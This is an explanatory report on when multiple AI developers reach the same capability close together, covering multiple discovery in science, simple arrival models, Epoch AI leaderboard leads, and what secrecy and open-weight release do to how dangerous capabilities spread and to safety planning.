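# When several developers reach the same AI capability at about the same time: effects on its spread and on safety work

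## What does it mean for developers to reach an AI capability independently?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers often reach the same ability within weeks or months of one another, and people who use their systems can reach the same result within hours. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two groups that submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, filed their paper at 10:35 a.m. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, filed his three hours and 18 minutes later. Neither paper was public when a doctoral student who knew both sides noticed the overlap. Both papers credited the core ideas to the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

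These were two users of one model, not two developers, but when developers reach a capability at about the same time, it also matters how much each of them did alone. This affects catastrophic risk, because some AI capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a biological weapon, could do damage on a very large scale. Suppose one company gets there first and holds its model back. If its rivals are a few weeks behind through their own work, holding the model back delays the capability's spread by a few weeks. If they are close only because they copy from it, better security at that company could delay the spread much longer. If they all draw on the same published papers and the same chips, security at one company changes little, while limits on chips or publication would slow all of them.

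In this report, a *capability* is something an AI system can reliably do, stated with the test that shows it. For example, "takes over a particular simulated office network in at least half of its attempts" is specific enough for two developers to compare when they reached it, while "good at hacking" is too vague. A *frontier developer* is a company or state project whose best model is at or near the highest measured level. A *holder* is anyone who can use a capability, whether as its developer, as a customer or by running a copy of the model. In the cryptography case, OpenAI was the only developer, but Ragavan, Ananth and Sahai were also holders.

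The *lead* is how long only the first developer has a capability. The *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a particular later model or class of models. If one company passes a test in April, a rival passes it in July and a small free model passes it the next January, the lead is three months and the small model's lag is nine. How many people can use the capability in the meantime depends largely on how the developers release it. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Under *restricted access*, the developer admits only vetted users or releases the model only with safeguards that the developer controls.

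### Separate work, copying and shared inputs

*Independent arrival* means reaching a capability without using another developer's model, weights, code or unpublished methods. The clearest historical examples involve work that nobody else could have seen. The eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and others made them again without knowing of his work. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* takes this example from the sociologist Robert K. Merton.

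Copying can look much like independent discovery to outsiders. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, quotes a letter by the American surgeon William Halsted about cocaine as an anaesthetic. Halsted wrote that a Viennese colleague, Wölfler, had declared the drug useless in surgery, and that he had shown Wölfler how to use it. Before Halsted left Vienna, Wölfler published an enthusiastic newspaper article that did not mention him. This is only Halsted's account, but readers of the article could not have told whether Wölfler had worked out the method himself. In AI, the corresponding suspicion usually concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

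The cryptography proofs are an example of shared inputs. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month, and both took it to the same model. Ragavan let the model run for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds, while Ananth and Sahai used it through a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles, to help models propose and criticise solutions. The proofs also had older material in common. The construction that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that the Ottawa professor Anne Broadbent and several collaborators had published earlier in the year. "You kind of feel like you gave it on a silver platter," Broadbent told Scientific American. The new contribution was a proof that the construction gave stronger security.

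The two proofs are still independent by the definition above, since neither side took anything from the other. But they are not statistically independent, because learning that the model had solved the problem for Ananth should have raised anyone's estimate that it would solve it for Ragavan. Frontier developers who read the same papers and buy the same chips are in a similar position, to a lesser degree.

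Dated private records are the best evidence against copying. The submission times show that each cryptography paper existed before the other was public, and a developer's training logs and internal test results could show the same if they predate a rival's release. If the records are later than that release, an investigator has to check what access the second party had to the original, and whether its work repeats arbitrary details such as mistakes or odd turns of phrase. Shared quirks don't prove copying, because both parties may have picked them up from a common source, so the investigator also has to look for one.

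The effect of shared inputs is harder to isolate. The ideal test would cut them off and see whether the coincidences continue, and wars have created conditions close to this. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share. Before 1914, the titles of American papers were about as similar to those of German and Austrian papers as to those of other American papers, but the similarity between the two sides' titles weakened with each year of war. Scientists on the two sides were drifting towards different questions instead of finding the same answers in parallel. The war also changed what governments wanted from their scientists, so the delayed journals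 may not explain all of the drift. But there is similar evidence from the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems.

### How common is multiple discovery?

Sociologists call it a *multiple discovery* when two or more people or groups separately make the same finding or invention. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace), and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They took the cases from histories of science and included some discoveries made decades apart, such as Mendel's 1865 results on heredity and their rediscovery in 1900.

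Merton gave the standard explanation. He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem, whether because society needs an answer or because the science itself led them there. Two years earlier he had made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons, which only one person makes, are the cases that need explaining. Part of his evidence was that scientists worry about priority because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery. On this view, as the historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes it, a singleton is only a multiple that the first discoverer forestalled.

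It is hard to see what evidence could refute this, since any singleton could be a forestalled multiple. Merton himself pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others worked on it and failed. He warned funding bodies that if they cut "wasteful duplication" by supporting only one or two teams per problem, an apparently inevitable discovery might not come for a long time.

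Lists of famous cases also leave out the total number of discoveries, so they can't show how often different people independently make the same one. Clancy therefore uses studies that estimate a rate: a survey by Hagstrom, a near-census of protein structures by Hill and Stein, a text analysis by Painter and colleagues, and a study of patent records by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds.

| Study | How the researchers looked for multiples | Rate |
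|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom (1974) | Survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians in 1966; 1.2% said a rival had already beaten them on their current project | About 2.5% of projects, if respondents were on average halfway through |
| Hill and Stein (2020) | Protein structures that teams deposited in a confidential databank before publication, 1999–2017 | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues (2020) | New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011, that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6% of terms (197 of 3,488); Clancy thinks 2–3% more plausible, since one author may have written both papers |
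| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) | US patent office decisions on which of two applicants invented first, 1998–2014 | About 0.02% of successful applications (1,329 decisions, 6.3 million applications) |

The protein figure is the most reliable, because the databank recorded finished work before either team could have read the other's paper. Another study, by Bikard, found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same brackets. These pairs are useful examples of simultaneous discoveries, but they can't show how often such discoveries happen, because only papers with enough citations and accessible citing texts could qualify.

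A discovery picked at random is made independently by another team perhaps one time in forty, or much less often. Important discoveries are duplicated more often. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before starting work, and found that the structures with higher predictions drew far more teams. The most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, a figure he picks for illustration, it falls to 12%. He concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in ideas whose importance people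 can see in advance, and little in other ideas.

AI capabilities with an obvious market, like the promising proteins, are likely to attract duplicate work. Duplication may also be more common among AI companies than among scientists. A scientist who learns that a rival has published will often drop the project, since most of the credit goes to whoever is first, and an inventor who finds the patent taken has to stop. But a company that sells AI still needs the capability in its own product after a competitor has announced it.

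### Could multiples be mere coincidence?

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton objected to inferring inevitability from multiples, because chance can produce them without any influence from the intellectual climate. If a thousand researchers each pick one of a thousand problems at random and solve it, about 368 problems will have no solver, another 368 will have one, and 264 will have two or more. About 42% of the 632 solved problems would then be multiples by chance alone.

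The general version uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event happens when there are many separate chances for it and each is small. Let m be the mean number of successes per problem. The chance of no success is e^−m and the chance of exactly one is m·e^−m. The chance of two or more is what remains, 1 − e^−m − m·e^−m. Historians only ever see discoveries that somebody made, so this has to be divided by the chance of at least one success:

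P(made at least twice, given that it is made) = (1 − e^−m − m·e^−m) / (1 − e^−m)

For m = 1 the result is about 42%, as with the thousand researchers, and for m = 5 it is about 97%. The lower value is a problem for Merton because 37% of possible discoveries are never made when m = 1, even though many of those that are made are multiples. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with many discoveries being missed. Multiples and inevitability go together only when m is high. At m = 5, fewer than 1% of possible discoveries are missed.

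Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested whether real multiples follow this curve. They used Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's 1,434, another 880 from the protein databank and a set they built from citation records using the disruption index. The index is high when later authors cite a paper but not the work it built on. Li, Lin and Wu counted two papers as a multiple if each displaced the same predecessor. In all four collections, more discoveries had many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts.

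That counts against a single value of m for all of science, though chance may still play a large part. If some problems attract fifty teams and others one, a pooled count will have a long tail even when luck alone decides each case, and the protein data suggest that attention is about that uneven. The citation method can both overcount and undercount independent discoveries. Li and colleagues treat Franklin and Gosling's 1953 paper as an independent proposal of the double helix alongside Watson and Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's unpublished X-ray results, so their proposal was partly borrowed. The index can also miss a coincidence when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025).

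The Poisson model rests on two assumptions that both look wrong for AI. The blog post *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) sets them out for mathematical theorems: the problem does not get easier with time, and the number of people who solve it in the next interval does not depend on how many have already solved it. In AI, chips and published methods improve from year to year, so a task that no developer can do now may soon be within reach of all of them. And once one developer succeeds, the others know that it can be done, even if they copy nothing. Both effects tend to bring successes closer together in time than chance alone would.

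The Poisson formula is less accurate for a field with a handful of strong teams, because each team's chance of success is not small. Suppose five well-funded developers each have an even chance of reaching some capability within a given period. If their chances are statistically independent and at least one succeeds, the probability that a second does too is 84%. (The Poisson formula, with m = 2.5, gives 78%.) It is then normal for two companies to reach the same capability in the same period, and weak evidence that either copied the other. Shared inputs raise the probability of a second success. In the extreme case, where all five succeed or fail together, a second success is certain once there has been a first, but there is a 50% chance that nobody succeeds, compared with 3% when the chances are independent. None of these figures measures the length of the lead, since two arrivals a week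 apart count the same as two a year apart if both fall within the period.

By the same rough calculation, if one of the five developers stops and the other four keep their even chances, the probability that at least one of the four reaches the capability is still 94%. If something such as scarcer chips, less publication or a common agreement lowers each one's chance to one in ten, that probability drops to 34%.

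## How often do AI developers arrive together, and why?

Since early 2024, the highest-scoring AI model has usually lost the top spot within two months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for almost a year, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. Epoch counts this lead as 352 days because it dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February, the date in the model's version name. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

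The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead "has changed hands 17 times", but in at least three of those changes OpenAI overtook its own model. Its o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024. After 96 days o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. In 2025 GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 against 150.0 for GPT-5, a tiny difference compared with the confidence interval around each score, which is nine or ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

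In early 2026, four companies were too close to rank with any confidence. These are Epoch AI's scores for their flagship models, leaving out OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions:

| Release date | Developer | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.3 | 152.4–163.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 153.1–164.2 |
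| 19 February 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | 153.4–164.0 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in February. Neither had time to copy the other's finished model, but a company can choose when to release a model it has finished. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that included staff from frontier companies, says that researchers at these companies often use new models in their own work before the public can. Two companies may therefore have reached a capability closer together, or further apart, than their release dates suggest.

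### Reasoning models and the Mathematical Olympiad

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released early versions of o1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, two Chinese companies also released reasoning models. DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. Moonshot reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5.

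OpenAI's announcement had given rivals the outline of the method. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. It also said that performance kept improving as it spent more computing power on this training and on the model's thinking time. It did not publish the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their methods, and both had rewarded their models mainly for correct final answers instead of grading each step. DeepSeek had also tried grading the steps and searching through branching sets of possible solutions, but reported that neither worked well at scale, and Moonshot used neither technique.

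The two companies seem to have worked largely independently of each other. They used different training algorithms, and DeepSeek had published its own in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Both owed more to OpenAI than to each other, because they knew from its September announcement of o1 what kind of training to scale up. Learning from a public announcement is compatible with independent arrival as defined earlier, but distillation, which OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of, is not.

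The size of the gap depends on the test. On the AIME, R1 matched the December version of o1 after about a month. On Epoch AI's broader index, an updated R1 from 28 May 2025 scored 142.2, about the same as o1's 142.7, so DeepSeek may have needed more than five months to match o1 overall.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced, two days apart, that their models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Each model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, writing its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. Two days is too short to copy a training method, so neither result can have depended on the other's announcement.

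But the short gap is little evidence of when either company acquired the capability, because the contest takes place once a year. If one model had been good enough in March and the other only in July, both would still have passed in July. Google DeepMind had come close a year earlier with 28 points, a silver-medal score, using programs that wrote proofs in a formal language and took up to three days on a problem. OpenAI attributed its 2025 result to a general-purpose reasoning model, trained with new reinforcement learning methods and given more computing power when answering. Google DeepMind also cited new reinforcement learning techniques, and said that its model explored several solutions in parallel. Neither company published enough for an outsider to tell how similar the two methods were.

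### Why developers arrive close together

Published research gives every developer much the same starting point. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and in 2022 they showed that models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out their reasoning. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They estimated that, over that period, techniques shared across the field cut the training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Several companies also adopted later methods at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up roughly when frontier developers turned to reasoning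 models and reinforcement learning.

Similar growth in computing power matters more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. Across all models, they attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance to techniques particular to one developer. In their regression, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% correct answers to about 69%.

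If performance follows compute, developers who expand their computing power at a similar pace will pass the same threshold at similar times. Suppose that every developer multiplies its training compute by g each year, and that the leader has k times as much as a rival. The rival reaches the leader's present level after

ln k / ln g years

With g = 4, a rival with half the leader's compute is six months behind, and one with a tenth is 20 months behind.

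Mertens and colleagues find that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, but they start from Meta's Llama 2 70B as the best model of the first period, which ran to September 2023. This is a weakness because GPT-4 was already out, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 26 times as much compute for it. Some models also fit the pattern badly. The Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, used almost five times as much compute for Falcon-180B as Meta had for Llama 2 70B, but Falcon-180B scored slightly lower. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out four weeks apart in 2025 with scores of 147.4 and 150.0, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute. Epoch marks its compute estimates for both models as speculative, but if they are even roughly right, two companies can reach similar scores at about the same time with very different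 amounts of compute.

Common benchmarks give developers the same targets. A company that wants customers to compare its model favourably with a rival's has a reason to work on whatever the well-known tests measure. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, models near the top of the range turned compute into scores 186 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. They suggest that some developers may have aimed specifically at mathematics. Companies that prepare for the same tests will also look more alike on those tests than on tasks that nobody scores.

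Researchers take unpublished methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the company that ended GPT-4's lead. In mid-2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Less than a year later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored about the same as the models Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the new staff may not have been the reason it caught up. If a recruit does bring an unpublished method, the new employer has not reached the capability independently, but outsiders can rarely find out what a recruit passed on.

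An announcement can help rivals even when it contains no method, because they learn from it which line of research works. Suppose a company has five equally promising ideas, only one of which will succeed, and needs four months to test each. Testing them one after another would take a year on average. If a competitor's announcement reveals which idea works, the company needs only four months. The case of o1 fits this pattern, since two companies succeeded about four months after OpenAI's announcement. But one of them, DeepSeek, was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics and might have succeeded at about the same time without the announcement.

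### Two proofs from one model

The two cryptography proofs of July 2026 show in more detail what happens when researchers share an AI tool, because both sides have described how they worked. The problem was to encrypt a message in a quantum state so that an attacker who intercepts it cannot split it into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. In the solution, the key is a random choice among 4ⁿ − 1 possible measurements on n quantum bits. The sender encodes a 0 or a 1 as a random state for which the chosen measurement gives +1 or −1. Two receivers who each hold one part, and then learn the key, can both be right half the time simply by agreeing on a guess in advance. The proofs show that they can do hardly any better:

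P(both receivers are right) ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · √(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 quantum bits, the limit is about 50.05%.

In *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, Ragavan (2026) calls Ananth and Sahai's construction and proof "essentially identical" to his own. The only substantive difference is in the proof of one intermediate step. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier without success, Scientific American reported. This time, the model proved only weaker limits in the first few rounds, mostly with an established technique called sum-of-squares. Ragavan pushed it to look for a simpler argument about the sizes of matrices, and it produced a complete proof in the sixth round. Ananth and Sahai reached nearly the same proof with a different set-up.

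Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai have since merged their papers into *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (2026). In it, they say they chose the research question without AI and used AI for the approach and the proof. They describe their original efforts as "concurrent and independent extended conversations" with the model.

Other researchers were close behind. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi posted a study of a wider family of encryption schemes that includes this one. Ananth and colleagues describe that study as concurrent and independent, but *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) presents it as a generalisation of Ananth and Sahai's result. In August, Ananth and a separate team of three proved closely related theorems about when one kind of security implies another. AI may not be the main reason for this cluster, because the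 field was already converging on the problem. Several groups had published partial solutions earlier in the year, each with a drawback such as slow encryption or weaker security.

A simple calculation shows how a shared tool could make such coincidences more common. If an AI model can solve a given problem either for everyone who asks or for no one, then once one team has succeeded, any other team that asks will succeed too, however hard the problem is. With 20 other teams, each with a 10% chance of asking, the chance that at least one gets the same result is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each team instead has to solve the problem by itself, with the same 10% chance of trying but only a 5% chance of success when it tries, that figure drops to about 10%.

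In this model, as discoveries become more frequent, they also become less independent. If the tool can't solve the problem, everyone who relies on it fails, and adding more teams that use it doesn't help. The assumption that the tool works equally well for everyone is too strong, since Ragavan needed several rounds of redirection. Even so, Ananth had expected others to reach the same result. He told Scientific American that "everybody has access to it".

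Evidence from larger samples is mixed. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) tested 12 models from four developers on tasks based on 102 papers in materials science and biology, with ten outputs per model for each paper. Hypotheses from different developers' models were nearly as similar in meaning as repeated outputs from a single model. A research group that consults several AI systems may therefore gain little variety.

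Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found less convergence when people did the work. He compared code submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a data-science platform, measuring literal wording and underlying approach separately. The wording had become more alike, but he found no evidence that the approaches had. Kaggle contestants choose among an AI's suggestions and have a reason to differ from their competitors, while the hypotheses in the other experiment came straight from the models. Neither result settles what happens when AI agents carry out a whole research project. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that no one had directly tested whether relying on the same model makes such agents' analytical choices more alike. The paper's subtitle describes the agents it tested as "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent".

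Unlike the cryptographers, frontier developers each have their own tool. Toner and colleagues report that frontier companies already use their best models to help build better ones. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. If different companies' tools produce similar ideas, as the experiment with 12 models would suggest, the companies could still make discoveries closer together in time. But a company whose best model speeds up its research may decide to keep that model to itself for longer, as the workshop report points out. It could then build a lead that nobody outside the company can see.

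### Long leads and failed attempts

GPT-4 is the clearest example of one developer holding a capability alone for a long time. By the end of 2023, other developers had released Llama 2 70B (Meta), Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) and Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral AI). Epoch AI scores these at 113, 111 and 118, against 126 for GPT-4. The scores show how far behind the three developers were, but all three had used far less compute than OpenAI, so the scores don't show that they made a full attempt to match GPT-4 and failed.

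Failed attempts to reproduce a capability are hard to find, because a company that tries for months to match a rival and then gives up has little reason to announce it. DeepSeek published an unusual account of methods that did not work for R1, but that project succeeded overall. Without records of failed projects, nobody can say how often a developer that tries to reproduce a new capability succeeds within a few months.

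People are also more likely to remember near-simultaneous releases, because two announcements two days apart make a good story, while a capability that one company holds for a year stops being news. Epoch AI's count is less prone to this bias because it includes every model that took the lead, whether or not others were close behind. But it covers only models released since GPT-4, because Epoch's data on earlier ones are sparse. Earlier models may also have had long leads, although Epoch thinks this unlikely.

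The median lead of seven weeks also counts long and short leads equally. GPT-4 accounts for only one of the 18 leads up to June 2026, but for about 29% of the days. OpenAI led for another 313 days in two unbroken runs, the first with o1-mini and o1 and the second with o3-pro and GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore ahead for more than half of the period, even though most individual models were soon overtaken.

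The index also leaves out some of the capabilities that matter most for safety. Epoch's table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The top-ranked model at the time was one that anyone could pay to use. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release.

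## How long does the first developer stay alone?

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year, while most later leaders lost the top spot within about two months. Two simple models of when developers reach a capability help explain why some leads last longer than others. The numbers in the calculations were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for real companies.

### Two models of arrival

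Suppose that N teams are working towards the same capability, and that each succeeds at random at a constant rate r. If r is 1/24 per month, a team has about a 4% chance of success in any month and would need 24 months on average by itself. Together the teams succeed at a rate of N·r, so the first success comes after 1/(N·r) months on average, which is 4.8 months with five teams. The other N − 1 teams then carry on. Because the rate is constant, the work they have already done makes no difference to how much longer they need, and the expected lead is

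1 / ((N − 1)·r)

The first developer's lead averages 24 months with two teams and 6 months with five. With five teams, the lead has a 15% chance of lasting less than a month and a 14% chance of lasting more than a year.

Economists often make the same assumption about patent races. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) credits it to Loury and calls it one of the standard ways to model competition in research. The assumption also works when teams move at different speeds. Each team's chance of coming first is its rate divided by the sum of all the teams' rates (*Optimal Sequential Contests*, 2018), so a team that works twice as fast as each of its four rivals wins a third of the time.

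The common-trend model makes the opposite assumption, that every team is on the same path and will arrive at roughly the same date. Each team's arrival differs from that date by a random amount, normally distributed with standard deviation s. With five teams, the first arrives on average 1.16·s before the common date and the second 0.50·s before it, so the expected lead is about 0.67·s. If s is three months, the expected lead is two months, and the last team arrives on average seven months after the first.

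| Illustration | Constant rate, 24 months alone | Common trend, s = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead, two teams | 24 months | 3.4 months |
| Expected lead, five teams | 6 months | 2.0 months |
| Expected gap from first to last of five | 50 months | 7.0 months |
| Chance of a lead over a year, five teams | 14% | Less than 0.01% |

The leads in the right-hand column are short mainly because s is small. In the constant-rate example, the standard deviation of a single team's arrival time is 24 months, eight times as large as s.

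For the leading AI developers since 2024, the common-trend model fits better. If the rate of success were constant, a company that had spent 23 months training larger and larger models would be as far from success as on the day it started. That is hard to believe when performance largely follows compute and the main developers buy more of it every year. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. For the models that led from September 2024 to April 2025, the confidence intervals are about three to five points wide. That is two and a half to four and a half months of progress at this pace, so the index cannot reliably measure a two-month lead between two particular models.

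The common-trend model fits other cases badly. If s had been three months in 2023, a lead as long as GPT-4's would have been almost impossible, but OpenAI's rivals had used much less compute and were not yet on the same path. Chinese developers also seem to follow a later path instead of scattering around the American one. Epoch AI puts their models seven months behind on average and never less than four, so adding such a developer to the race does little to shorten the leader's time alone. The constant-rate model better suits a capability that depends on an idea nobody can schedule. One company might be alone for two weeks or two years, and its rivals' spending would not reliably predict how long.

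### What secrecy buys

A developer with a new capability can publish its method or keep it secret. The delay that secrecy imposes on a given rival is

time the rival would need unaided − time it would need with the published method

If a rival would need 24 months to reach the capability by itself and 3 months with the first developer's method, keeping the method secret delays the rival by 21 months. If the rival is close enough to need only 2 months by itself and 1 month with the method, secrecy delays it by one month. The developer then has less reason to withhold details that outside researchers could use.

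The capability spreads as soon as the fastest rival reaches it, so secrecy may delay the second arrival much less than it delays a typical rival. In the constant-rate example with five teams, a second team succeeds after six months on average even if the leader publishes nothing. If publication would let every remaining team succeed within three months, the average wait would fall to 2.4 months rather than three, because one of the four might succeed sooner on its own. Secrecy therefore delays the second arrival by an average of 3.6 months, although it delays each individual rival by about 21.

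A secret can also leak. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a withheld capability that outsiders can acquire by several routes, including their own research, theft, distillation and a competitor's release. If each route has a constant rate and the routes are independent, their rates add up. A rival that would need 24 months to develop the capability and 12 months to steal it, on average, will have it after

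1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months

Secrecy now extends the first developer's lead by five months instead of 21, compared with the three months it would have after publishing. Most of the benefit of keeping the method unpublished therefore depends on preventing theft. Commey acknowledges that assuming independent rates rules out common shocks, such as a single leak that helps every rival at once.

Rivals can learn from the mere fact that a company has succeeded, so the company may want to hide that too. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* analyses firms that do not know how difficult the first stage of a project is. If one firm announces that it has finished this stage, the others become more confident that they can too. In the model, firms that are free to stay silent announce such a success only if it comes early in the race.

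If AI companies stay silent for the same reason, governments lose time they could have spent on protection. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that what society can do about a catastrophic capability depends on the time between the developer telling a government and the capability reaching malicious or irresponsible actors. It recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. If a capability will reach such actors in six months, a developer that says nothing for the first four months leaves the government only two months to act.

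Secrecy can be worth much more to a company than to the public. In the patent race that *Distributional Competition* (2026) models, each firm wants the whole prize, while society gains only from the discovery arriving earlier than rivals would have made it. Similarly, when a company withholds a dangerous method, the public benefits only from the added delay. The company may also earn money from being the sole supplier. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it gives defenders any useful time. A company's decision to keep a method secret is therefore weak evidence that the delay makes anyone safer. (How a short lead affects the company's own safety effort is a separate question.)

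### The second developer and the first open release

A second developer's arrival ends the first developer's lead, but it may not give anyone else access. If both companies serve only vetted customers, the second will probably turn away the same people as the first. For many kinds of misuse, the arrival of the *first unrestricted holder* matters more. This is a developer that has the capability and releases it without restriction, most often as an open-weight model. One such developer is enough, because malicious actors can use its model in place of equally capable restricted ones, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns.

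Suppose that after the first developer, which restricts access, another developer reaches the capability every m months, and that each of them releases it openly with probability q. On average it takes 1/q developers before one does so, and the average wait for an open release is

m / q

If m is two months and q is 0.25, the second developer arrives after two months and the first open release comes after eight months on average. The second developer has a 25% chance of releasing openly, which would end both waits at once. The chance that none of the six developers who arrive in the first year releases openly is 18%. Doubling m or halving q would double the average wait for an open release to 16 months. Secrecy and chip controls mainly affect m, while laws and agreements about release affect q.

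DeepSeek's R1 may have ended both waits on the same day, the wait for a second developer to match OpenAI's o1 and the wait for an open-weight model to do so. R1 matched o1 on the AIME, and DeepSeek published the weights the day it announced the model. The first wait ended earlier if another company had already matched o1 in private. The two waits could differ for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to partners in April 2026. Across AI capabilities, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

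The formula assumes an unlimited number of developers. If only four more can reach the capability, there is a 32% chance that none of them releases it openly. q can also change over time. A company that arrives fifth has little exclusivity to protect, and it may publish its weights to attract users or, as Commey notes, to turn a competitor's product into a cheap commodity. Developers also change their own policies. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the largest version for 264 days before releasing it. Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model through its own servers in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, but few people could run the model themselves because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. A thief could also make the capability openly available by publishing a stolen model.

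Defenders can use this time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this for software flaws, using Mythos Preview as its main case. In the paper's model, an attacker prepares an attack faster than a defender ships a fix, so releasing a new AI model to both on the same day favours the attacker. Giving defenders the AI model early leaves attackers one generation behind.

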